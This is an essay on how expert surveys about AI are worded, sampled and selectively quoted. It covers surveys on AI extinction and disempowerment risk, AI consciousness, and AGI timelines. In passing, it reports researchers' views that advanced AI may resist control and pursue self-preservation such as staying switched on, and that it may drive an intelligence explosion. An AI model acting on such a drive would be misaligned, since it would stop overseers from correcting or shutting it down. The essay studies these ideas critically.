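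Some of AI Impacts' questions require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which not every researcher expects. Dietterich objects to this wording, saying that almost any result could then support an alarming conclusion.

The objection applies to the question with five possible outcomes. A researcher who thinks such machines are impossible could honestly answer 20 percent there while thinking the risk is zero. But the three direct questions don't assume that such machines will exist, and their respondents were, if anything, more likely to say at least 10 percent. So the assumption doesn't explain the high numbers, though it is a good reason to quote the direct questions instead.

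Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He told Scientific American that it "emphasizes baseless speculation about human extinction" without naming a mechanism, and that such talk distracts people from urgent problems. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments on members of the public found no such distraction. The survey's question about losing control does name a mechanism, though a very broad one, and its answers were the highest of all. That may not reassure van Erven, because describing how something could happen often makes it feel more likely. A detailed account of how AI kills everyone might have raised the answers further.

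O'Donovan and colleagues object more fundamentally that AI Impacts treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that asking for a probability hides how uncertain and varied their views are. A median does hide variety, but AI Impacts also published the shares and the spread of answers, which show that views varied widely. The London question left out different information, because respondents could report only one main worry and could not say how likely it was.

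Scientific American also raises the issue of funding, since AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so the group has little reason to please anyone, and that it spent about $100,000 of its funding on payments meant to reduce bias. AI Impacts has published its questions, so readers can check those even though they can't check anyone's motives.

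The Scientific American article is itself a small example of selective citation. It quotes three of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey, and all three are critical. Its headline says outright that the survey exaggerates, while the line underneath says only that the survey "may have been biased". Many of the January 2024 headlines it was responding to were no better, reporting a 5 percent chance that AI could wipe out humanity when the direct questions had also covered severe and permanent disempowerment. Grace concedes that this shorthand can mislead, since some respondents commented that they had something other than extinction in mind.

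### Different experts, different numbers

Other groups besides AI Impacts have collected estimates, which vary greatly depending on who is asked. Karger's 2022 tournament included 88 *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, as well as experts on AI and on other threats. Newer groups have been surveyed since about 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the answers a panel gave in May and June 2026. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk polled attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers.

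| Group and year | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38 percent |
| AI experts in the same tournament | The same | 3 percent |
| General existential risk experts in the same tournament | The same | 4.75 percent |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment (three wordings) | 5 or 10 percent |
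| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI catastrophe kills over 10 percent of people by 2100 | 2 percent |
| Expert panel, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 10 percent |
| Safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 | 25 percent |

The surveys in this table asked different questions, so their results don't form a single scale of concern. The tournament's forecasters estimated the risk of extinction alone, while AI Impacts' respondents also counted disempowerment, and two of their three groups were given no deadline. These differences could account for the whole gap between 3 and 5 percent. The tournament also had few experts, so its 3 percent is uncertain, with a likely range of about 0.5 to 10 percent.

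Comparisons within the tournament are safer, because everyone estimated the same thing. The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. Perhaps the experts understood something about AI that the superforecasters didn't, or perhaps people who choose to study a danger tend to find it more likely. The numbers fit both explanations. Superforecasters don't always give the lower estimate. On the 2026 panel, they put the chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050 at 70 percent, and the experts put it at 62 percent.

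The same panelists gave both estimates. They put the risk at 2 percent in the slow scenario, where AI is a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10 percent in the rapid one, where it can match or surpass the best humans at intellectual and physical tasks. A writer who reported that "experts see a 2 percent risk" or "experts see a 10 percent risk" without stating the scenario would misrepresent the panel. The threshold is also lower than extinction, since the death of one person in ten would count. A world in which AI took power without killing many people would not.

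The 25 percent figure from safety leaders needs the most careful interpretation. Most people who attend such a summit have already decided to work on existential risk, so they are likely to give higher estimates than other experts. The lowest of the 59 answers was 5 percent, the same as the usual median among published AI researchers in 2023. The question also didn't mention AI, so answers could include the risk from nuclear war or an engineered plague. Much of the 25 percent may also refer to outcomes other than death. One attendee put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad.

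The 25 percent figure is still a fair description of what this group thinks, and the group knows the arguments better than most. Citing it in a headline as the view of "AI experts", without explaining how the group was formed, is selective citation.

The individual estimates that Axios collected in September 2026 ranged from 10 to 25 percent. These would have been ordinary at the summit. Among the published researchers surveyed in 2023, they would have been above the usual median but not unusual, since between 38 and 51 percent of that group said at least 10 percent. Hubinger's estimate is the exception because it covers only the next decade. Most of AI Impacts' respondents had a century or longer in mind, so a similar number from Hubinger is much more pessimistic.

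Somebody who says 2 percent is not clearly a dissenter either, because 42 percent of the 2023 respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5 percent. Dissent is easier to identify at the far ends. Field mentions the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who estimates a 99 percent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI. The highest answer at the summit was 95 percent. Field places LeCun at the other end, since he considers the chance effectively zero. All the medians in the table are higher than that, and the superforecasters' median is the closest to it.

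Other surveys of AI researchers have found broadly similar results. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and others, in which authors at two of the same conferences gave a median probability of 2 percent to an extremely bad outcome. In a 2022 survey of computational linguistics researchers, 36 percent agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Someone who dismisses the danger could cite the 64 percent majority who disagreed. But "plausible" doesn't specify a probability, so two people who both think the chance is 3 percent could answer differently.

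### Do sceptics know less about the arguments?

Field's own survey was about why researchers disagree. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The rest included around 100 doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts and fellows of an AI safety programme. About 10 percent responded, giving a sample of 111.

Respondents' beliefs tended to fall into two groups. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, and tended to think that future systems won't have goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that people might not be able to control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group knew less about safety researchers' concepts, such as *instrumental convergence*, the prediction that advanced AI systems with very different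 goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on.

Field concludes that unfamiliarity with AI safety seems to influence how people judge the risk. The influence could also run the other way, since people who find a danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Recruiting from a safety fellowship also strengthens the pattern, because its fellows are by design both worried and well read. About 9 percent of the sample were safety researchers. Asked to rate on a five-point scale how far they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, they averaged 1.6, compared with 3.3 for academics and 3.6 for people in industry.

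AI Impacts' larger sample only weakly supports the theory that low estimates come mainly from ignorance. People who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave estimates similar to or somewhat higher than those of people who hadn't. If ignorance were the main reason for low estimates, the gap would probably be bigger. This result doesn't quite contradict the finding about technical terms, since thinking about a subject isn't the same as knowing its terms.

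The abstract of Field's paper wrongly states that only 21 percent of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. In the paper's own table, 63 percent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, so the other 37 percent knew at least a little about it. The 21 percent appears to be the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. A journalist who reads only the abstract and quotes its figure will make the experts look more ignorant than they were.

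Field's respondents are also hard to sort into camps. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that people generally overstate those risks. These add up to 120 percent, so if everyone answered both questions, at least a fifth of the sample agreed with both statements. Either camp could claim these people by citing only one of their two answers, but they may believe that the danger is real but exaggerated.

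### Slowing down

Several surveys have also asked researchers how fast AI should develop. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. According to the article's summary, unease is "no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners". The summary omits the number of people surveyed and the question wording.

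Earlier surveys also found unease among people who weren't campaigners. In 2023, AI Impacts asked what speed of progress over the next five years would make people most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five percent chose somewhat or much slower, 27 percent the current speed, and 39 percent somewhat or much faster. Tech Brew (2025) reported that in the London survey a year later, four in ten respondents said AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible, while 29 percent said it should. Forty-nine percent of Field's respondents wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon" or never.

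In order of publication, the figures are 35, 49, 40 and over 50 percent. A writer could quote only the first and the last to suggest that the profession is changing its mind, which may be true but can't be established from these figures. Someone happy with the current speed would belong to the 27 percent in 2023 and could still reject "as quickly as possible" in London. AI Impacts didn't offer stopping as an option. "Frontier" development covers only the most advanced systems, so a researcher could want to halt it and speed up everything else. Each survey also reached a different set of people, and the four figures might have been much the same even if nobody had changed their mind.

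The best way to detect a real change in opinion is to ask the same kind of people the same question again, as AI Impacts does. The median probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes was 5 percent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between the last two rounds, the mean fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share of respondents who said at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent. The 2022 round is the source of the slogan that half of AI researchers see at least a 10 percent chance of extinction. One could accurately have reported either that worry was steady or that it was falling, in a year when warnings about AI were getting far more attention than before.

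The four publication venues that AI Impacts added in 2023 could explain part of that fall, although respondents from the old and new venues had similar opinions. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its FAQ lists those results as "coming soon". The latest published round is therefore from October 2023, and the London answers are from June and July 2024, before companies released the first reasoning models. An article that cites either survey as evidence of what AI researchers think now is relying on opinions that predate major changes in the technology.

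## Surveys of experts on AI consciousness

After Richard Dawkins wrote about Claude, the *Guardian* gathered responses from researchers, including the philosopher Jeff Sebo. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter, which follows work on AI consciousness, Sebo thought that current AI systems are unlikely to be conscious, but that Dawkins was right to ask and the idea will become more plausible over time. A writer could quote only Sebo's doubt about current systems to show that experts think Dawkins is wrong, or only his other remarks to show that they think Dawkins has a point.

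Sebo addressed whether any present AI system is conscious, whether a future one could be, and whether the possibility justifies doing anything now. A "no" to one of these questions doesn't settle the others. Someone can doubt that present systems are conscious and still support precautions, just as most homeowners buy fire insurance without expecting a fire.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, put versions of all these questions to 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. The researchers had published in leading machine-learning venues in 2022. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, most of whom worked on AI, philosophy, forecasting or "digital minds", meaning computer systems capable of subjective experience. The PhilPapers survey, a large poll of academic philosophers,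 asked in late 2020 which groups, from adult humans to particles, have some conscious members.

| Group | Present systems | Future systems | Precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | Median probability 1 percent | Median 70 percent by 2100 | 68 percent want safeguards now |
| American adults, 2024 | Median probability 5 percent | Median 60 percent by 2100 | 85 percent want safeguards now |
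| Digital minds panel, 2025 | Median probability 4.5 percent | Median 65 percent by 2100 | Mixed views on a moratorium until 2040, leaning slightly in favour |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 3 percent accept, 82 percent reject | 39 percent accept, 27 percent reject | No comparable question |

The typical AI researcher in 2024 thought that no existing AI system was conscious, but that one would probably exist by the end of the century. Most wanted safeguards, but only 17 percent agreed that developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience, while 59 percent disagreed.

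### Reading the researchers' answers

The median of 1 percent hides a lot of disagreement. The mean was about 12.5 percent. If half the researchers answered 1 percent or less, the other half must have averaged at least

2 × 12.5 − 1 = 24 percent.

The statement "AI researchers see a 1 percent chance that AI is conscious" fairly describes the typical answer but leaves out some respondents who took the possibility much more seriously.

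Even specialists can misread these figures, which are median probabilities rather than shares of people. *AI and Consciousness*, a book draft by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, reports that 25 percent of the surveyed researchers expected AI consciousness within ten years and that 70 percent expected it by 2100. But if every researcher had given a 25 percent chance for 2034, the median would have been the same and none of them would have expected conscious AI by then. The 2100 median does imply that at least half the respondents thought it likely by that date, but it doesn't show the exact share. Schwitzgebel was warning readers against certainty in either direction, so this looks like an honest mistake. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same numbers correctly.

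The wording of Dreksler and colleagues' question affected the answers, as it had in the AI Impacts survey. AI researchers who were asked how likely conscious AI was by given years gave a median of 70 percent for 2100. Those who were asked when it would reach given probabilities gave a median year of 2100 for 90 percent. The second group couldn't answer "never", which may have made their forecasts too early. A writer who wants conscious AI to sound almost inevitable can still quote the 90 percent figure.

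The figure of 68 percent who wanted safeguards is even easier to misquote. They agreed with a statement about preventing potential risks and harms, which didn't specify the risks or who might suffer them. Someone could have agreed out of concern for lonely teenagers who fall in love with chatbots, or for the chatbots themselves. When Dreksler and colleagues asked whether the welfare of AI systems with subjective experience deserved protection for its own sake, both researchers and the public were largely divided.

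They also asked how confident people would need to be that a system had subjective experience before giving it at least some moral consideration. The researchers' median answer was 65 percent. Their median estimate for present systems was 64 points lower, and their median forecasts don't reach 65 percent until late this century. Some advocates of AI welfare think a realistic possibility is enough, so two people could agree on the probability that a chatbot is conscious and still disagree about whether it deserves moral consideration.

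Only 6.2 percent of the researchers who received the invitation took part, so non-response bias is possible here too, though the invitation didn't mention consciousness. The answers also predate two and a half years of rapid progress in AI.

### Panels, philosophers and a model

Caviola and Saad recruited partly through digital minds research groups and AI safety organisations, and they warn that their panel probably overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important. The median estimates were 90 percent that digital minds are possible in principle and 73 percent that anyone will ever create one. The panel was never meant to represent experts in general, though its figures could be used to support a headline about what "experts" think. Caviola told the PRISM podcast *A Future with Digital Minds?* that his own estimates were perhaps slightly lower than the panel's, and that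 he is a social scientist rather than an expert on consciousness.

Oddly, the panel's long-range forecasts weren't higher than those of ordinary AI researchers. Both groups expected the chance to reach 50 percent by 2050, and the panel's median for 2100 was five points lower. The definitions may explain this. Caviola and Saad told respondents to count only digital minds whose capacity for welfare was at least roughly that of a typical human, so a machine with minimal experience wouldn't qualify. But they also counted brain simulations, which would tend to raise the forecasts. These differences make it hard to say which group is more inclined to believe in conscious AI.

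About 1,090 philosophers answered the PhilPapers question on other minds. Only 3 percent accepted that some current AI systems were conscious, compared with 7 percent for some plants. For future AI systems the figure was 39 percent, slightly above the 35 percent for flies. A writer could report that fewer than four in ten philosophers accepted that some future AI systems will be conscious, or that acceptance outnumbered rejection by about three to two. These summaries give very different impressions, and both omit the remaining third of respondents, who neither accepted nor rejected the idea.

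Pablo (2019), in *PhilPapers survey mini-series*, asked users of the forecasting site Metaculus to predict the share of philosophers who would accept consciousness in future AI. They forecast 52.7 percent, more than 13 points above the actual share. People can misjudge the distribution of expert opinion even when they are trying to estimate it.

For *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026), a team from the research group Rethink Priorities and its collaborators asked experts to rate language models from around 2024 on features that various theories associate with consciousness. Six experts answered questions about every feature, and ten others answered some of them. A statistical model then turned the ratings into probabilities of consciousness. The overall probability was around 8 percent, according to the Digital Minds Newsletter.

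That 8 percent depends heavily on the model's starting probability. The team's starting probabilities centred on one in six, or odds of 0.2. A probability of 8 percent is odds of about 0.087, so the ratings cut the odds by a little more than half. The same cut would lower a starting probability of 50 percent to about 30 percent, and one of 1 percent to less than half a percent. These figures are approximate because the model combines several theories. The ratings are rather weak evidence against consciousness in those systems, and it would be wrong to say that "experts put the chance at 8 percent" because none of them had to give that estimate.

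Caviola and Austin Smith interviewed 29 experts in 2026 about how to govern digital minds. According to the newsletter, all 27 who were asked about American state bills banning legal personhood for AI raised concerns. An expert can have concerns about a bill and still support it, so reporting this as unanimous opposition would overstate the finding. Most of those interviewed also thought that legislation was premature.

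### Nobody has an agreed test

It isn't obvious whose opinion should count most. AI researchers know how the systems work, but Dreksler and colleagues caution that they may understand mental concepts differently from specialists in the mind. Neuroscientists know a good deal about which brain activity accompanies human experience, but not which parts of it a machine would need to be conscious. Philosophers know the arguments but disagree about them. In the PhilPapers survey, the most popular account of consciousness, with 33 percent support, was *functionalism*, the view that consciousness depends on what a system's parts do rather than what they are made of.

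Consciousness researchers are a fourth population, drawn from several of these fields. In a survey at their association's annual meetings in 2018 and 2019, a majority of 166 respondents thought that machines could have consciousness. Like the philosophers, they answered before ChatGPT existed, so neither result shows what neuroscientists think of recent chatbots.

A good test for AI consciousness would make these surveys less important. Doctors can check a new pregnancy test on people they already know are pregnant, but as *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) points out, nobody has independently established which machines are conscious. Tests designed for brains can also go wrong when researchers apply them to machines. In one check using simulated data that varied smoothly, the statistical models behind a human test reported two distinct states 651 times in 1,000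 at one setting. The human test also concerned only whether information becomes available to the rest of the system, not whether the system feels anything.

Another approach is to make a checklist of features from several scientific theories of consciousness and see how many an AI system has. Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper* notes that one prominent checklist covers only theories on which consciousness depends on how a system processes information. If consciousness depends instead on something about living cells, an AI could have every feature on the list and feel nothing. The result is still useful, but anyone quoting it should mention that it assumes consciousness depends on information processing.

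In 2026, the philosopher David Chalmers reviewed the available tests and argued that none can settle whether an AI is conscious and that the evidence on both sides is weak. If a large majority of experts agreed, that would still be some evidence, but much weaker than agreement among a large majority of doctors reading the same X-ray.

### Lemoine and the philosophers

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, claimed that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. The story got wide coverage. Google put Lemoine on leave and later fired him.

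The 2020 PhilPapers survey was the best count of expert opinion then available. In it, 900 philosophers rejected consciousness in current AI systems and 37 accepted it or leaned that way, a ratio of about 24 to 1. The survey predated Google's announcement of LaMDA, and most of these philosophers weren't specialists in AI. But a report that set Lemoine against one critic would have given readers little idea of how lopsided opinion was.

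Individual experts on either side were easier to find. In the *Economist* essay *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, the cognitive scientist argued that machines were at least decades from the necessary self-knowledge. He added "please don't hold me to this", because the world was changing faster than he had expected. That February, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI had written that large neural networks might already be "slightly conscious". A reporter could have quoted Sutskever to make Lemoine look like part of a trend, or quoted Hofstadter without his caveat to make the question look settled for decades.

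Dreksler and colleagues cite coverage in the *Atlantic*, *Wired* and *Slate* that dismissed the claim or called it a distraction. The *Atlantic*'s headline was "How a Google Employee Fell for the Eliza Effect", a reference to a simple 1960s chatbot that people had credited with understanding them. These articles didn't present Lemoine as speaking for half of a divided profession, but they drew more attention to one engineer's opinion, while few people had read the table of the 900 philosophers' responses.

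Geoffrey Hinton, who has much better credentials, has since made a similar claim. Osmar (2026) wrote an advocacy article about Hinton's statement, *I Believe They're Already Conscious*, which opens by saying that Hinton's opinions matter. They do, and he also has an argument, which scantra describes in the blog post *The Changing Landscape*: if tiny devices replaced your neurons one at a time, each doing the same job as the neuron it replaced, you would presumably stay conscious, so an artificial network doing similar work might be conscious too. Critics can dispute how similar the work is. But the argument would be just as good if Lemoine had made it, and Hinton's endorsement adds only one person to a count of expert opinion.

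### What 124 signatures showed

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) identifies consciousness with how a system's parts affect one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. According to IIT, an ordinary digital computer has almost no consciousness, however sophisticated its software, while some very simple physical systems may have a little.

In 2023 researchers announced the results of an experiment that compared integrated information theory (IIT) with global workspace theory. Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who favours IIT, wrote in Scientific American that the experiment had not settled the question because the evidence was partially conflicting. That September, 124 scholars signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They were complaining partly about selective reporting, because news reports had presented IIT as a leading, well-tested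 theory when, in their view, the experiments hadn't tested its central claims.

The signatories included well-known consciousness researchers, so hostility to IIT wasn't confined to a few cranks. But the signatures don't show what share of the field agreed. The 124 signatories would make up about a quarter of a field of 500 people, or about 2.5 percent of a field of 5,000. Nor can we count everyone else as a supporter of IIT. Some people may never have seen the letter, and others may have thought the theory was wrong but scientific, a view they had no way to express through the letter.

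An earlier survey, *An Informal Internet Survey on the Current State of Consciousness Science* (Michel, Fleming and colleagues, 2018), found that global workspace theory was the most popular theory overall, while IIT did best among people who weren't experts on consciousness. This fits the signatories' complaint that IIT's public reputation had exceeded its standing among specialists. But the survey was informal, and several of its authors later signed the letter. Asking which theory is most promising also can't show how many people think another one is pseudoscience.

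Some of the replies came from people with serious doubts about IIT. Chalmers said the theory had many problems, but compared labeling it pseudoscience to dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute. Ruan and Li (2024), in *Two Levels of Integrated Information Theory*, argue that much of the criticism comes from a gap between the theory's account of complex, autonomous systems and its further claim to explain consciousness. They think its problems are "far from being" pseudoscience. The experiment gives these replies some support, because a theory whose predictions can fail is at least partly testable. The signatories answered that those predictions weren't the important ones. That disagreement is about what makes a theory scientific, and more signatures on either side wouldn't resolve it.

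The same people now disagree about AI. In October 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Seth, Block and Tononi (2026), *Three reasons why AI is not conscious and perhaps never will be*. Fleming, who signed the 2023 letter, quotes its conclusion that the research community's default position "should therefore be that AI is not conscious". This is a recommendation to the community from three of its members, but without the word "should" it would become a report of what the community thinks.

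Fleming objects that the comment separates intelligence from consciousness by defining intelligence as doing, or performing functions. Any ability that a scientist could measure in an AI then counts as intelligence, however closely it resembles something that goes with consciousness in people, so no experiment measuring such abilities could ever count in favour of AI consciousness. Fleming has a point, but it doesn't address the comment's other two arguments, about whether computation is enough for consciousness and whether the material matters. Anil Seth's own view is also less certain than a headline might suggest. In Big Think, he put the odds of real artificial consciousness, on AI's current path, at "certainly much lower than 15%".

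### Anthropic and Suleyman

Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. In October 2026, the company announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?*. The ban took effect on 12 November and covers only extreme cases, so users can still swear at Claude over coding mistakes. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, says that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. In 2025, he called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous". More recently, he has argued that models will become very hard to control if developers teach them in training that their welfare matters, TechSpot reported in December 2026.

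Some people at Anthropic think AI may now be able to suffer, but a sympathetic article about the ban would overstate the case if it attributed that view to AI developers in general. Amanda Askell, who helps shape Claude's character at Anthropic, put the probability that current AI is conscious somewhere between 1 and 70 percent, according to the Digital Minds Newsletter. Writers can quote whichever end suits them, but only the full range conveys that she doesn't know. The bottom of her range matches the median estimate among AI researchers in 2024. The ban also doesn't show that Anthropic thinks its models are probably conscious, since an easy precaution can make sense even if the probability is low.

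An unsympathetic article that quoted Suleyman and added that experts agree with him would be only partly right. Most of those surveyed thought present systems were unlikely to be conscious, though many were less certain than he is. The typical AI researcher expected machines to have subjective experience by 2100, so Suleyman's statement can't be presented as a general expert view that they never will. The surveys don't show who has more support on precaution, because the 68 percent who wanted safeguards might have been thinking of his own concern that people will mistake a product for a person. In a *Nature* commentary, he urged developers to "engineer the illusion of consciousness out" of their products, a safeguard that a researcher could also want.

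Dreksler and colleagues asked about AI systems that respondents were confident had subjective experience. They found more agreement than disagreement that such systems deserve certain protections, such as respect and the kind of care people give pets. Anthropic's ban protects systems that may have no subjective experience, so an article that cited this result in support of the ban would be misapplying it.

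Both companies also sell AI, and people have suggested commercial motives for each position. Troy (2026), in *The AI Consciousness Trap with Dr. Anil Seth*, notes that shortly before what could be the largest stock offering in history, Anthropic's training document for Claude allowed that the model might be conscious. The philosopher Will MacAskill argues that AI companies have strong incentives to train their models to deny being conscious. Either motive might be real, but neither is evidence about whether the models feel anything. The possible motives are a good reason to rely on surveys of experts, where they exist, rather than an AI company's account of what experts think.

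## Surveys and forecasts on what AI can do

People can soon check many claims about what AI can do, because anyone with a set of problems and their answers can test how many a system solves. For example, the prediction that an AI system will score at least 60 percent on a particular test by December would be false if no system had reached that score by then. The claim that AGI is inevitable can't be disproved this way, because it has no deadline and experts don't agree on what would count as AGI.

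### What 76 percent doubted

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an academic society, published a report on the future of AI research, along with a survey of its community. The survey had 475 respondents, of whom 67 percent gave academia as their main affiliation and about a fifth were students (AAAI 2025). Seventy-six percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" (building bigger models with more data and computing power) was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

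The 76 percent may be a share of fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Just over 55 percent chose reasoning, and 31 percent chose robots and other AI with a body. If the AGI questions were as popular as the ones on reasoning, the 76 percent would be about 200 people rather than 361.

The question also covered only one route to AGI, and it didn't cover dates. Someone who expected AGI by 2030 from a mixture of language models and logic software could still have answered "very unlikely". Quite a few respondents may have held this view. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 62 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic.

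Some news reports were careful. Barfield (2025), in *Startups and academics clash*, kept close to the survey's wording and cited the result in support of LeCun, who had said that "just scaling up" language models won't lead to human-level AI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* also applied a result about current approaches in general to language models. This inference is fair, because anyone who thinks that scaling up all current approaches will fail should also think that scaling up one of them will fail.

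Other reports attributed views to the respondents on questions they hadn't been asked. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* said most of those polled thought tech companies had reached a dead end and that money wouldn't get them out of it. Landymore's headline was *Majority of AI Researchers Say Tech Industry Is Pouring Billions Into a Dead End*. But a data centre can make money without producing AGI, and Dietterich, who contributed to the AAAI report, told Live Science that some AI startups would probably be "wildly successful".

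Some headlines also added a claim about timing. The headline of Mezha's *Researchers warn* goes on to say "AGI is still a long way off". Slashdot's *Why We're Unlikely to Get Artificial General Intelligence Any Time Soon* excerpts a *New York Times* article that accurately cites the survey as a finding about today's methods. The article says the missing idea could arrive tomorrow, though the industry would then need years to develop it. Someone who read only the headline would think the researchers had made a forecast.

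Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed the conclusion to "a panel of hundreds" of researchers. The panel had 24 members, and the hundreds were survey respondents.

Live Science also reported that 79 percent of respondents thought perceptions of AI's abilities don't match reality, and presented this as a sign of hype. As worded, the figure would include anyone who thought the public underestimates AI. The article had already cited some respondents as saying that benchmark scores had plateaued and that OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 had never appeared, but OpenAI released GPT-5 that August.

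It will be hard to tell from later events whether the 76 percent were right. Companies have since improved their models partly by training them to reason at length before they answer. Even if everyone agreed that a system released in 2028 was AGI, the respondents could still attribute it to new methods and the companies to scaling up the old ones.

### What 51 percent thought inevitable

In the London survey, 51 percent of AI researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24 percent disagreed and 25 percent chose neither. A researcher can think that AGI is bound to come and that scaling up won't bring it, so a writer comparing this result with the AAAI result can't conclude that the field changed its mind or that the two surveys contradict each other. If the same people had answered both questions and given these percentages, at least 27 percent of them would have held both views, because 76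 and 51 add up to 127.

O'Donovan and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined. Tech Brew defined it for readers as a system that performs as well as or better than humans at most tasks, a common definition, but not one the respondents saw. The question also had no timeline, as Tech Brew pointed out, so someone who expected AGI in 2400 could have agreed with it.

Researchers' main worries about AI differed depending on whether they thought AGI was inevitable. Among those who did, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment as their main worry and 2 percent named hype. Among those who didn't, 1 percent named existential risk or alignment and 10 percent named hype. A reporter who finds experts by asking around about the dangers of AI will therefore tend to meet people who think AGI is coming, while one who asks about hype will tend to meet people who don't.

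Surveys that ask for dates get unstable answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of such work, notes that AI Impacts' respondents in 2023 gave a 50 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, 13 years earlier than the 2060 date given by respondents the year before. Grace and colleagues also asked the 2023 respondents a similar-sounding question, when AI would be able to fully automate every occupation, and got 2116. The review adds that nobody can check how well calibrated experts are on AGI, because it has never arrived and they have no track record of predicting it.

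### Shares reported as chances

The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to build a track record of forecasts about AI through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Since June 2025, it has regularly asked more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public for forecasts that can be checked against later events.

Some of the questions people care about most are too vague for that, so the institute described three scenarios for 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform much. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes every human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The moderate scenario lies between them. The institute chose the panel as the judge and asked respondents to predict what percentage of panellists would pick each scenario,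 in December 2030, as the closest match to the real world.

The average expert gave the rapid scenario 23 percent and the slow one 28 percent, which leaves 49 percent for the moderate one. The institute first reported that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario. In November 2025 readers raised two objections. One was that the scenario only had to be closer to reality than the other two. Panellists might still choose the rapid scenario for a world with superhuman programmers but no cancer cures and bad novels, so the chance that everything in the scenario comes true must be lower than the chance that it is the best match.

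The other objection was that 23 percent is a share of votes, not a probability. A pollster who predicts that a candidate will get 55 percent of the vote may be 90 percent sure that the candidate will win.

How much difference this makes depends on how far the panellists will agree with one another in 2030. Suppose that a respondent expects a share *a* of them to choose the rapid scenario if it really is the best match, and a share *b* if it isn't. If *p* is the chance that it is the best match, the average share to expect is

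*a* × *p* + *b* × (1 − *p*).

Setting this equal to 23 percent and solving for *p* gives the chance that the respondent must have had in mind.

| Panellists who choose "rapid" if it is the best match | Panellists who choose it if it isn't | Implied chance that it is the best match |
|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0 percent | 23 percent |
| 80 percent | 10 percent | 19 percent |
| 60 percent | 20 percent | 8 percent |
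| 50 percent | 5 percent | 40 percent |

(The shares in the first two columns are invented.)

The objection is correct, and the error could be negligible or very large. The original wording would have been right if respondents expected a unanimous panel, but the 2025 panel disagreed widely about AI, and there is no reason to expect unanimity in 2030. The table assumes that respondents gave the average share they expected. If they gave the share they thought most likely, the formula doesn't apply and the chance can't be calculated from their answers.

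The institute accepted the criticism and now says that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" the rapid scenario fits best. The new wording is accurate but works much less well as a headline. Anyone who quotes the first version is quoting a result that the institute has withdrawn.

### Twenty-five interviews

Surveys can show how many experts hold a view but seldom why they hold it. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports 25 interviews from August and September 2025 on whether AI will take over AI research. The fear is that this would cause an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI builds better and better AI until people are no longer needed in the process.

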